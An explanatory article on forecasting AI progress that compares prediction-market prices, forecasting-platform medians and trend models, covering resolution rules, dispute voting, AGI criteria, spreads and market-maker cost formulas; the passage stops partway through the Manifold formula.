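# Prediction Markets and Trend Models for Forecasting AI: When to Trust Which

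## Markets, forecasting platforms and trend models: what each number means

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually reach the public as a single number, such as a 70 percent chance that a company releases a model by June, or a median date for human-level AI. These numbers come from three main sources. Traders on a *prediction market* buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a rough probability. Users of a *forecasting platform* enter probabilities directly, and the site publishes a pooled figure. Researchers fit a *trend model*, an explicit formula, to past measurements and extend it forward with a stated uncertainty. A *crowd forecast* is any forecast pooled from many people, such as a market price, a platform's estimate or a survey median.

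All of these methods can be used to forecast the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2026. The research group Epoch AI builds this index by combining scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale. A single benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that models solve nearly all its hardest tasks and it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones.

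On Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders bet on bands of scores. In April 2026, prices implied a 28 percent chance of a score between 170 and 175, 26 percent for 175 to 180 and about 28 percent for anything below 170, so the median was roughly 174. Extrapolating from Epoch AI's data gives a lower figure. The record has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). It stood at 158.6 in early March 2026, and ten more months at that pace would bring it to about 170. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey whose question the Manifold market copies, provides a pooled human estimate.

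### How a price forms

A contract on Polymarket, an exchange where people trade real money, pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A new market has no price until somebody offers, say, 60 cents for Yes and somebody else offers 40 cents for No. Their combined dollar backs one contract of each kind, and whoever is right collects it. After that, traders post bids (the most they will pay) and asks (the least they will accept), and the exchange lists the open orders in an order book. If the best bid is 34 cents and the best ask is 40, the site shows the midpoint, 37 percent, although a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would get 34. If the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site instead shows the last traded price, which can be stale.

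A 30-cent price is read as a 30 percent probability because of the expected return on a bet. Someone who thinks the event is 40 percent likely expects a 30-cent contract to return 40 cents on average, so they buy it. Someone who thinks it is 20 percent likely does better by buying No at 70 cents. Their orders push the price up and down until the money on the two sides balances.

A market price can differ considerably from traders' average belief, though. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, describe a result by the economist Charles Manski. Suppose that traders are equally rich, do not mind risk and stake everything on the side they favour. At a price of 30 cents, exactly 30 percent of them must be buying Yes, because only then do the numbers of Yes and No contracts match. Those buyers put the chance above 30 percent and the other traders put it below, but the price doesn't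 show how far. If the Yes buyers think 31 percent and everyone else thinks zero, the average belief is about 9 percent. If the Yes buyers are certain and everyone else thinks 29 percent, it is about 50 percent. In general, the average can lie anywhere from p² to 2p − p², where p is the price. Other economists found that the price equals the average belief if traders size their bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth and opinions are spread symmetrically. This equality fails for the other utility functions in the same standard family.

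Market prices track probabilities more closely in practice than in theory. Bürgi and colleagues collected over 300,000 prices from Kalshi, the largest federally licensed prediction market in the United States, for contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices grew more accurate as closing time approached. Very low prices were an exception, which matters for AI questions with small probabilities. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money. Going by that record, a 5-cent price implies a probability well under 5 percent.

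Kalshi got its licence in November 2020 and can operate without the stake limits that held back earlier American markets. In the years that Bürgi and colleagues studied, a trader who accepted somebody else's offer paid a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, or about 1.5 cents at a price of 30 cents. Kalshi lists fees, bid–ask gaps, uneven trading on the two sides and attitudes to risk among the reasons Yes and No prices may not add up to a dollar. One of its inflation markets in May 2025 offered Yes at 32 cents and No at 72. Buying No at 72 cents is the same trade as selling Yes at 28, so those quotes only placed the probability between 28 and 32 percent, before fees. A market's *liquidity*, the amount of money traders can move near the current price before it shifts, varies enormously between contracts.

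Manifold runs on play money. Traders who want more points still have an incentive to buy whatever looks underpriced, but people with valuable information and no interest in points have little reason to trade there.

### Pooling without trading

Metaculus, the best-known forecasting platform, asks each user for a probability and publishes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight. Its help pages give an example of a question open for five days. Alex forecasts 80 percent throughout, Bailey forecasts 60 percent but withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day at 20 percent. The published figures for the five days are 70, 60, 60, 50 and 50 percent. The ten-point drop on the fourth day comes from Bailey's withdrawal, since Alex and Cedar kept their forecasts. Such jumps are smaller when hundreds of people forecast. On an AI question with few forecasters, it is worth checking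 whether a change came from news or from someone withdrawing.

A median also gives every forecaster equal weight. The essay *Metaculus and medians* quotes a complaint that this makes a bluffer count as much as an expert, because nobody can bet heavily on being right. The complaint seems fair, but equal weighting also limits the influence of cranks and stops one wealthy participant from moving the figure much.

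Metaculus rewards forecasters with scores, leaderboards and prizes instead of trading profits. *Less Noise, More Truth*, published by Metaculus, reports that the platform's forecasts beat real-money markets on the 2022 US midterm elections. That is one election and the company's own account, but it suggests that accuracy doesn't require cash stakes. When a page lists several mutually exclusive outcomes as a question group, Metaculus pools the forecasts for each one separately, so the percentages may not add up to 100.

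Expert panels and surveys involve no trading and usually aren't updated continuously. The organisers choose whom to ask, put the same questions to everyone over a few weeks and report medians, often by group. Separate medians show differences between groups that a single market price would blend together. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster (a person selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

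The wording of a survey question can outweigh every other influence on the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The phrases differ in meaning, since only the second requires businesses to deploy the technology, but 69 years is a large gap for that difference to explain.

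### What a trend model gives

A trend model gives a distribution for any future date, with a central estimate and a spread around it. For the Epoch index, the central estimate is 158.6 + 14t, where t is years since early March 2026. At the end of 2026, t is 0.82 and the estimate is 170. Solving the formula for t gives the date when the estimate reaches a given value, which for 175 is about May 2027.

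Forecasters usually estimate the spread from how far past scores fell from the trend line. Epoch AI's published intervals, such as 156 to 161 for the March record, cover uncertainty about what a model scores now, but a forecast needs uncertainty about models that nobody has released yet. If, for illustration, the errors at year-end follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the trend model gives a 50 percent chance of a record of 170 or more and about an 11 percent chance of 175 or more.

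The April prices on Manifold put about 73 percent and 45 percent on those same two outcomes. The four-point gap between the medians looked small, but the upper-tail probabilities differ fourfold because traders gave real weight to a speed-up and a straight-line trend doesn't allow for one. By autumn the record was 166, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The trend line reaches that value in mid-September. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) puts those two newer models at the top of the index, so the year-end result is still open.

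Some researchers build *structural models*, which forecast from assumed causes such as computing power, research effort and automation instead of only extending one measured series. These models can represent a speed-up, but their assumptions are hard to check. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to one uncertain input, the computing power of the brain, can move some models' dates for human-level AI by decades.

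### Scoring a forecast

The standard score for yes/no questions is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take three invented forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab releases its next model by June | 80% | Yes (1) | 0.04 |
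| A benchmark record passes 90 by December | 60% | No (0) | 0.36 |
| A regulator bans a chatbot this year | 10% | No (0) | 0.01 |

The mean is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. A bolder forecaster who gave 95, 90 and 2 percent would have done better on two of the three questions but scored 0.27 overall, worse than always answering 50 percent, because the event given 90 percent did not happen.

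Squaring the error also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule without this property, which scores people by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects 0.58 points for saying so and 0.70 for claiming certainty, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70 percent and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

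*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: events given 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without having any useful knowledge, for example by giving 50 percent to every question in a set where half come true. Brier scores depend on the questions as well as the forecaster's skill. Metaculus points out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than about 0.21 on events whose true probability lies between 30 and 70 percent. A score of 0.10 on easy questions may therefore reflect less skill than 0.20 on hard ones, and a fair comparison requires forecasts of the same questions made at the same time.

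For quantities, such as a benchmark score or a date, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score. It treats the forecast as answers to a series of yes/no questions ("will the value be at most 160? at most 161?") and averages the Brier scores over the range.

### The case for markets and the case for models

Markets pay people to reveal what they know. An engineer who hears that a launch has slipped can profit by selling, and the sale moves the price even if the engineer tells nobody why. Prices can also move within minutes of news, which surveys can't do. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute launched its timelines survey on April 20, 2026, and on May 8, near the end of the survey, the evaluation group METR published a new result for the benchmark the survey asked about. Forecasting platforms fall between markets and surveys, because users can revise at any time but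 earn little by being first.

A market price doesn't show why traders settled on it, so a reader can't tell whether they were expecting a new model in November or just rounding. With an explicit model, a sceptic can read every assumption and test the formula by refitting it without the last year of data, then comparing its forecast with what happened. When a new measurement arrives, anyone can rerun the model and get the same answer.

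The weakness of a trend model is that it assumes progress will continue at its past pace, and this assumption has already failed on the Epoch index. Models without the reasoning technique improved by 6 points a year. At that pace, the record of 130 in June 2024 would have risen to 139 by December 2025, but the actual record was 155. Testing the model on earlier data would not have revealed this. A crowd of forecasters could at least have read the news in September 2024 and adjusted, though only their track record can show whether crowds adjust by the right amount.

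### Four types of AI question

How much these arguments weigh depends on what somebody is asking.

*Measured quantities* are benchmark scores, computing power, revenues and anything else published repeatedly on a stable scale. Trend models have the most data for these quantities, and crowds can consult it too.

*Dated decisions by companies or governments* include whether a lab releases a model before July or a legislature passes a bill this year. These questions favour markets because there is often no data series for a trend model to extend, and because a few people inside the organisation may already know the answer, though this also means some of the traders may be insiders.

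*Rare events and incidents*, such as a serious cyberattack carried out by an AI system, have few past cases, so a rough yearly rate based on those cases may be the only model available. Their probabilities are also small, and Kalshi's prices were least accurate at small probabilities.

*Distant or loosely defined milestones* are the hardest. The usual example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. A platform must define such a term with criteria that people can check before it can promise a *resolution*, which means declaring the outcome using rules and a source set in advance. Sarma and colleagues think these narrower definitions probably make market dates earlier than survey dates, because they are easier to meet. Traders' money also sits idle until the question ends.

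Many questions combine two types. The Epoch record for 2026 is a measured quantity, but it also depends on when labs release their models. If a lab finishes a strong model in November and holds it until January, that model won't count toward the 2026 record. It helps to split such a question, using the trend to forecast how well the next model will score and a crowd to forecast whether it will come out in time.

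## Finding out what the question will be settled on

A market price is a forecast of how someone will apply the question's written rules. Usually that is close to a forecast of the event in the question's title. But AI questions often use words like "best", "release" and "general", which the rules have to replace with something a person can look up. So before judging a price, it helps to read the rules and guess how often they would give the wrong answer.

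They can go wrong in two ways. The event can happen and the question still resolve No, or the event can fail to happen and the question resolve Yes. Leaving aside fees and traders' attitudes to risk, the price should be:

price = P(event) × P(Yes if it happens) + P(no event) × P(Yes if it does not)

Suppose a trader thinks a lab has a 70 percent chance of releasing a certain model by June. The rules are strict about what counts as a release, so she gives an 80 percent chance of a Yes if the model comes out. She gives a 5 percent chance of a Yes if it doesn't, because another product might fit the wording. To her, the contract is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 57.5 cents. Someone who read that price as her estimate of the chance of a release would be 12.5 points too low.

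To get back from the price to the event, invert the formula:

P(event) = (price − P(Yes if it does not)) / (P(Yes if it happens) − P(Yes if it does not))

With the same numbers this is 0.525 / 0.75, which is again 70 percent. The correction is only as good as the two guesses that go into it. If the chance of a Yes after a real release were 60 percent, the same price would imply a 95 percent chance of release. If it were 90 percent, the price would imply about a 62 percent chance of release. An answer above 100 percent or below zero means that a guess or the price is wrong.

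The false-Yes rate matters most for unlikely events. At a price of 6 cents, a 5 percent false-Yes rate implies a 1.3 percent chance that the event happens, while a 1 percent rate implies about 6 percent. Few people can tell those two rates apart by reading a rulebook, which is one more reason to distrust low prices.

### Leaderboards as judges

Nobody can look up which AI model is "best", so exchanges settle that question on a public leaderboard. The usual one is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) describes Polymarket's 2026 contract, which settles on Arena's text rankings as of noon Eastern time on December 31. In late September, Anthropic's contract cost 76 cents and OpenAI's cost 9 cents.

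The snapshot uses the rankings with "style control" off. Style control is a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Switching it on can reorder the table, so two traders who agree about every model could still disagree about which contract to buy. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* gives the rules for a separate 2025 market with the adjustment on.

Kalshi has sold contracts on the same leaderboard under different terms. One pays if a named model ranks first at 10:00 a.m. on a given date. Another pays if a company has the top model on any day before the date. If a company leads for a day in March but is fifth by December, the any-day contract pays and a fixed-date contract for December does not.

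The rule for ties can change what a contract is worth. Some of these contracts use a ranking that accounts for margins of error, so several models can share first place. Under the rules of Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a tie for first made every contract resolve No. By August 2026, the rules of Robinhood's *Best AI this week* instead gave the win to the tied model with the higher score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Suppose a hypothetical company has a 60 percent chance of having the highest-scoring model, and a 25 percent chance that another model is statistically tied with it if it does. Its contract is worth 45 cents under the 2025 rule and 60 cents under the 2026 rule.

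Kalshi's contract on the best coding model at the end of 2026 uses LiveBench, a benchmark site whose operators periodically rewrite the questions so that models can't memorise the answers. Under the contract's terms, set out in Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, the winner is the company with the highest "Coding Average" at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on the chosen date. Later corrections to the leaderboard don't count. If companies tie, Kalshi divides the $1 payout among them, rounding down to a whole cent.

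Polymarket ran a similar contract for the end of 2025, and the copy of its rules on Struct, a site for browsing Polymarket's markets, differs on several points:

| | Kalshi, end of 2026 | Polymarket, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | LiveBench Coding Average | LiveBench Coding Average |
| Time of check | 10:00 a.m. ET | 12:00 p.m. ET |
| Tie between Anthropic and OpenAI | 50 cents each | Anthropic wins, by alphabetical order |
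| No result available at check time | Kalshi decides payouts under its rulebook | Market stays open until the site returns |

Kalshi lists contracts for nine companies. A report in Chinese, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), points out that if any other company wins, all nine go to zero. That is plausible. On the leaderboard in late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, but a model from Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was fifth with 82.47. Abacus.AI made it by further training Kimi K3, the ninth-ranked model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If such a derivative won, Moonshot's contract would presumably pay nothing, even though Moonshot had done most of the work.

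商傳媒 also reports the forecasts of a panel of eight, whose median gave an unlisted company a 9.5 percent chance of winning. By that estimate, a set of one Yes contract on each of the nine listed companies is worth 90.5 cents. But in June, Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* showed Anthropic at 62 cents, OpenAI at 31 and Google at 6, which already add up to 99. Part of the excess may come from the gap between bids and asks, and traders in June may have seen less of a threat from outsiders. People often rescale prices to add up to 100 percent, but here that would be a mistake for anyone who takes the panel seriously. Rescaled to 90.5 percent, Anthropic's June price implies about a 57 percent chance.

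Exchanges can add an "Other" contract so that the full set of contracts covers every possible winner. The rules in Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8* include one for a market on Arena's rankings.

With contracts like these, it probably isn't worth estimating how well the leaderboard tracks the "best" model, because there is no agreed fact to compare it with. It is simpler to treat the leaderboard position as the event, and then decide separately whether that position matters for whatever decision the forecast is supposed to inform. (People can also try to distort a leaderboard on purpose, which is a matter for the section on manipulation.)

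### The same question at two prices

The same question usually has different prices on two exchanges. Gebele and Matthes (2026) measured these differences in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*. They collected 102,275 non-sports events from ten real-money platforms, from 2018 to August 2025. To find matches, they discarded pairs with different topics or dates, then used a language model to compare the rules of the remaining pairs in detail. About 6 percent of events matched or were closely logically related to an event on another platform.

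Even among the most heavily traded matched contracts, prices typically stayed 2 to 4 percent away from the level that would leave no profit after trading costs. In an ordinary financial market, traders would buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one until the gap closed. Here they can't cancel one position against the other, because the exchanges don't treat contracts with the same meaning as interchangeable. Gebele and Matthes call this "semantic non-fungibility". Someone who buys Yes for 60 cents on one exchange and No for 37 on the other is sure of a 3-cent profit but has 97 cents tied up until both contracts resolve. If that takes a year, a savings account may pay more.

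They attribute the gaps to these frictions, not to disagreement about the events. That seems mostly right, but their data include two markets that both the software and a human checker wrongly labelled as equivalent. Kalshi's market on the highest temperature in New York used the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's used the one at LaGuardia Airport, where readings often differ. Comparing outcomes afterwards revealed no other such error, but two markets' rules can differ for years before an event makes them resolve differently.

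A gap of a few points between exchanges is normal and not very informative. A gap of 10 or 20 points on a well-traded question more likely means that the rules differ. For example, *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, a page on the price-comparison site Prediction Hunt, pairs two different questions and gives Anthropic an "average" of 37.8 percent. Kalshi's LiveBench contract depends on coding test scores on a single morning, while the Polymarket contract is on which company will be first to reach 1550 on Arena's text leaderboard, a general popularity vote. The average isn't a forecast of either.

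Comparing logically related questions is a quick way to check their prices. If one question can resolve Yes only when another does, its price shouldn't be higher. For example, a contract on being first on December 31 shouldn't cost more than one on being first on at least one day that year.

### When names and categories change

A company can change what a question refers to. In 2025 the forecasting project AI Digest ran a survey, which Epoch AI later analysed. Four of its questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating how dangerous its models are in areas such as cybersecurity. One was whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, the risk that models manipulate people, from medium to high. The median forecast was 40 percent. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, and the organisers voided the question.

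Nobody can score that 40 percent. Since a voided question isn't scored, it made sense to answer with the chance of a higher rating if the category survived. That differs, perhaps by a lot, from the chance that models would become dangerously persuasive. The other three questions had a similar weakness because they also depended on what a company would announce about its own products.

A market's result can also depend on a product's name. Orrery, another site that collects market rules, lists the rules for a market on whether Google would release Gemini 3.2 by the end of May 2026. Video, music and robotics models with that version number didn't count. Neither did a new flagship called Gemini 4, so holders of Yes would have lost if Google had skipped a number and released something better. A public waiting list that anyone could join counted as a release, but a private test did not.

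A market's rules can also be broader than its headline question. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 after a directive from the US government, and traders could soon bet on when American customers would get it back. According to Struct's record of the rules, any model with the name "Claude Mythos" would also qualify, and the examples included names Anthropic hadn't used, such as Claude Mythos X. A new model under the Mythos name might therefore have counted while Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, so this situation never arose.

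These rules are long because their writers tried to anticipate such cases. A long rulebook probably makes disputes rarer, but each exclusion adds another way for a market to resolve differently from what its title suggests.

### Who decides

On Kalshi, staff declare the outcome. The terms for the coding contract let the exchange start a review "at its sole discretion" before paying anyone. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally resolves it. Survey organisers also resolve their own questions, often with imperfect data. Epoch AI notes that the AI Digest survey settled one benchmark question using a model that had attempted only five of the seven tasks, and that stronger models might have scored higher if tested.

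Polymarket uses UMA, a blockchain protocol, to resolve disputes. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* explains the procedure. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond of about $750. Others have two hours to challenge it by matching the bond, and if nobody does, the proposal stands. If challenges persist, UMA's token holders vote over about two days, and those who own more tokens get more votes.

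AI questions could easily produce a dispute like one in June 2026 over a bitcoin market. The market was on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. The Defiant (2026) reported that Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 and disclosed the sale in a filing on June 1, after the deadline. Two proposals to resolve the market as No were challenged. Yes traded at 12 cents during the dispute.

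By then the event had certainly happened, so P(event) was 1 and the formula reduced to price = P(Yes if it happens). The 12-cent price was therefore purely a forecast of the vote. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6 percent of the voting power went to No. One trader said he had lost $500,000. According to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, the main complaint was that the rules had changed after people had traded millions of dollars.

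An AI lab might run a benchmark on December 30 and publish the score on January 3. The score counts for the earlier year if the rules go by the date of the result, but not if they go by the date of publication, and many rules don't specify which date to use.

The lopsided vote on Strategy is weak evidence that the answer was clear, because UMA penalises voters in the minority and so encourages people to vote as they expect others to. A more serious worry is that voters may have bet on the outcome. Barron's (2026) took a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA had decided over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had live bets on the outcome, and in every one of those cases they voted the way they had bet. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a similar finding by the Wall Street Journal.

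This means that the judges often aren't impartial. It doesn't prove that anybody voted dishonestly, since a person who reads the rules as meaning No would both buy No and vote No. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion and that token holders want accurate rulings because a rigged system would make their tokens worthless. That argument is reasonable for someone whose wealth is mainly in UMA tokens, but much weaker for someone with more money in one bet than in tokens.

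Most rulings look predictable from the rules and the public record. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave disputed Polymarket questions to language models with web access, and the models' answers matched UMA's rulings about 89 percent of the time. But the models couldn't predict which questions would be disputed, so a reader probably can't either. Disputed events had a combined trading volume of about $972 million.

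How Polymarket settles questions may also change. Smith (2026), in *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*, reports that in October Polymarket was testing a new system with "modular oracles", interchangeable mechanisms for deciding outcomes. If it adopts them, the mechanism could differ from one question to the next.

### Narrow criteria or a panel: the case of AGI

All these problems are worst for AGI, because people disagree about what would count as it. Metaculus has replaced the term with fixed tests in two long-running questions, and its forecasters' median dates are among the most quoted AGI forecasts.

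The easier question asks for the date of the first "weakly general" AI. A single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a human, of the kind that would have won the silver medal in a contest called the Loebner Prize
- score 90 percent on a set of language puzzles that depend on common sense
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, after training on fewer than ten past papers
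- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of play

The harder question also has four criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. It must use robotic hardware to assemble a detailed scale model of a 1979 Ferrari from written instructions. It must average 90 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with at least 75 percent in every subject. It must also solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

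The median for the harder question fell from roughly fifty years away in 2020 to about 2031 at the start of 2025. The median for the easier one fell from around the early 2040s to the late 2020s in the spring of 2022, when several labs announced strong new models within weeks of each other, and it stayed near there through 2025. Both medians can change at any time, so any date quoted from them should include the day it was read.

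Some of the criteria are outdated. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019. Labs train today's models on much of the public internet, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that a model had been trained on fewer than ten SAT papers. Somebody also has to run the tests on one system and announce the result, and labs have little reason to spend time on an old video game. The question may therefore resolve well after the arrival of a system that most people in 2020 would have called weakly general.

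The harder question could mislead in a different way, because an AI system that did every office job in the economy but couldn't put together a model car wouldn't count. Leading models already average over 90 percent on the multiple-choice exam, so much of the remaining uncertainty is about robots and about whether anyone holds a proper two-hour Turing test. The median date is therefore a poor guide for someone who cares about unemployment among accountants.

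The alternative to fixed tests is to have a group of people judge whether a broad definition has been met. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its spring 2026 survey, with a question that resolves when more than half of its expert panel agree that AGI exists. The panel is to judge by a written definition of AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

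The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. For superforecasters the figures were 80 percent and 2047. People who quote the date can easily leave out the condition. An 80 percent chance overall and a 50 percent chance by 2050 if it happens give about a 40 percent chance by 2050. On the same condition, the experts gave a 75 percent chance by 2065. Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 puts the year by which AGI is as likely as not at around 2057, seven years later than the experts' conditional median. This figure is rough because it combines medians from different people's answers.

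A panel can use common sense about cases that no rule-writer foresaw. Developers can't game it by training a model for one particular test, and it doesn't depend on a contest or benchmark that may disappear. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion. Panel members may be slow to admit that a machine outperforms their own profession, or quick to be impressed. The panel's membership in 2045 will differ from today's, and nobody knows how. Few panellists will have checked performance in "every" non-physical occupation, so they'll be judging from an impression.

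I expect a panel to make smaller errors than fixed criteria over decades, but larger ones over a year or two, because a benchmark that exists today will probably still exist then.

 

### A checklist before using the number

1. Find the full rules, not just the title, and check whether anyone has changed them since trading began.
2. Note the source, the exact setting or column on it, and the time of the check.
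3. Look for outcomes that no contract covers, and for what happens in a tie.
4. Ask what happens if the source disappears, a company renames its product, or news of the event arrives after the deadline.
5. Find out who decides, and whether they can bet on the outcome.
6. Estimate the chance of a Yes with and without the event, then invert the formula. If the answer swings widely under reasonable guesses, look for a better question.
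7. Before comparing or averaging two prices, check that the same facts would settle both questions the same way.

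## Judging whether a price carries information

Clear rules don't help much if hardly anybody is trading. In early November 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic's initial public offering, traders could use Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* to bet on seven ranges of value or on no offering by the end of 2027. Total trading came to about $319,000. The headline chance of a value between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion was 66 percent, but the same page also showed 68 percent and 62.8 percent lower down.

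### Spread and depth

A Yes contract on that range cost 68.3 cents and a No contract cost 37.3. The best bid for Yes was a dollar minus the price of No, or 62.7 cents, so the *spread*, the gap between bid and ask, was 5.6 cents. The 66 percent was the midpoint, the 68 percent was the ask, and the 62.8 percent was close to the bid. The quotes only narrowed the probability to between about 63 and 68 percent.

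| Outcome | Best bid for Yes (cents) | Best ask for Yes (cents) | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.25 trillion | 0.6 | 2.4 | $12,323 |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 5.1 | 7.8 | $19,467 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 62.7 | 68.3 | $67,976 |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 15.0 | 21.0 | $127,216 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 3.2 | 11.1 | $52,326 |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | 0.3 | 0.6 | $17,232 |
| $2.50 trillion or more | 0.2 | 0.3 | $12,378 |
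| No offering by end of 2027 | 0.7 | 2.5 | $10,447 |

A spread of a few cents creates more relative uncertainty at low prices. The midpoint for the $2.00–2.25 trillion range was 7 percent, but the quotes were consistent with any probability from 3 to 11 percent.

Exactly one of the eight outcomes has to happen, so their prices should add up to a dollar. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) lists this among the checks on a market's internal consistency. The midpoints between the buying and selling prices pass this check, adding up to about 101 cents. But buying all eight outcomes cost 114 cents, and selling all eight brought in 88. The best available trades gave a range of 19 to 31 percent for the chance of a value of $1.75 trillion or more.

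The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value after its first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion, the border between the two leading ranges. So the payout could depend on exactly how the rules define the valuation.

The spread applies only to the first few contracts. *Depth* is how many contracts traders are offering at each price. Suppose the best bid is 38 cents, and sellers offer 200 contracts at 40 cents, 300 at 42 and 1,000 at 47. Buying the first 500 costs $206 and raises the midpoint from 39 to 42.5 percent, because the cheapest remaining offer is then 47 cents. Exchanges publish their order books, so you can calculate how many dollars would move a midpoint by five points. If a few hundred would be enough, the price may reflect only one person's opinion.

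How the midpoint moves after a trade is also informative. Dalen defines the *effective spread* as twice the distance between the price paid and the midpoint at that moment. The buyer in the example paid 41.2 cents on average when the midpoint was 39, so the effective spread was 4.4 cents. The *realized spread* uses the midpoint some time later instead. If the midpoint settles at 41 cents, the realized spread is only 0.4 cents, and the 4-cent difference suggests that the buyer knew something. If the midpoint falls back to 39, the trade probably carried no information.

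Qin and Yang (2026) studied 6,223 Polymarket markets in *Polymarket-v1 Database*. They estimated that in the median market, about 45 percent of the price movement after a trade lasted and the rest faded.

Large markets have the same problem for short periods. Polymarket's market on the winner of the 2024 US presidential election had a volume of roughly $3.6 billion (Crane and Strumpf 2026, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*), about 11,000 times that of the Anthropic market. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko 2026) reports that the price of a Trump win there jumped by 11 points around the June debate, but four hours later was only 2 points above its starting level. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, the price jumped by the same amount and stayed up. It is worth waiting a few hours before treating a jump as news.

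### What it costs to move a price

An order book needs somebody on the other side of each trade. Some markets instead use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The best-known formula for one is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. The operator picks a number, b. If traders hold Y contracts on Yes and N on No, then:

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

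price of Yes = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. Someone who buys only Yes leaves N unchanged, and the cost of moving the price from p0 to p1 simplifies to:

cost = b × ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p1))

With b = 1,000, moving the price from 20 to 40 percent costs 1,000 × ln(0.8 / 0.6), or about $288. The buyer gets 981 contracts, each paying a dollar if the event happens. If its true probability is 40 percent, they are worth $392 on average, so correcting the price earns an expected $105. With b = 100, the same correction earns about $10, which won't pay for an afternoon of research. A low b makes a price cheap to distort and also barely worth fixing. (A later section covers people who move prices on purpose.)

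The formula also shows why small probabilities tend to be too high. With b = 1,000, raising a price from 2 to 4 percent costs about $21. To push it back down, a trader has to buy No contracts at about 97 cents each, which takes $693 and earns at most $21. Sellers in an order book also have to put up a lot of money for a small gain, which may partly explain why buyers of contracts under 10 cents did so badly on Kalshi.

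Manifold uses an automated market maker with a different formula. Each yes/no market holds a pool of Yes and No shares. When somebody bets on Yes, the program adds that many of both kinds to the pool, then hands over Yes shares until the product of the two counts is back to its old value. (Markets that open away from 50 percent use a weighted product.) If L is the square root of that product, the cost is:

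cost = L × (√(p1 / (1 − p1)) − √(p0 / (1 − p0)))

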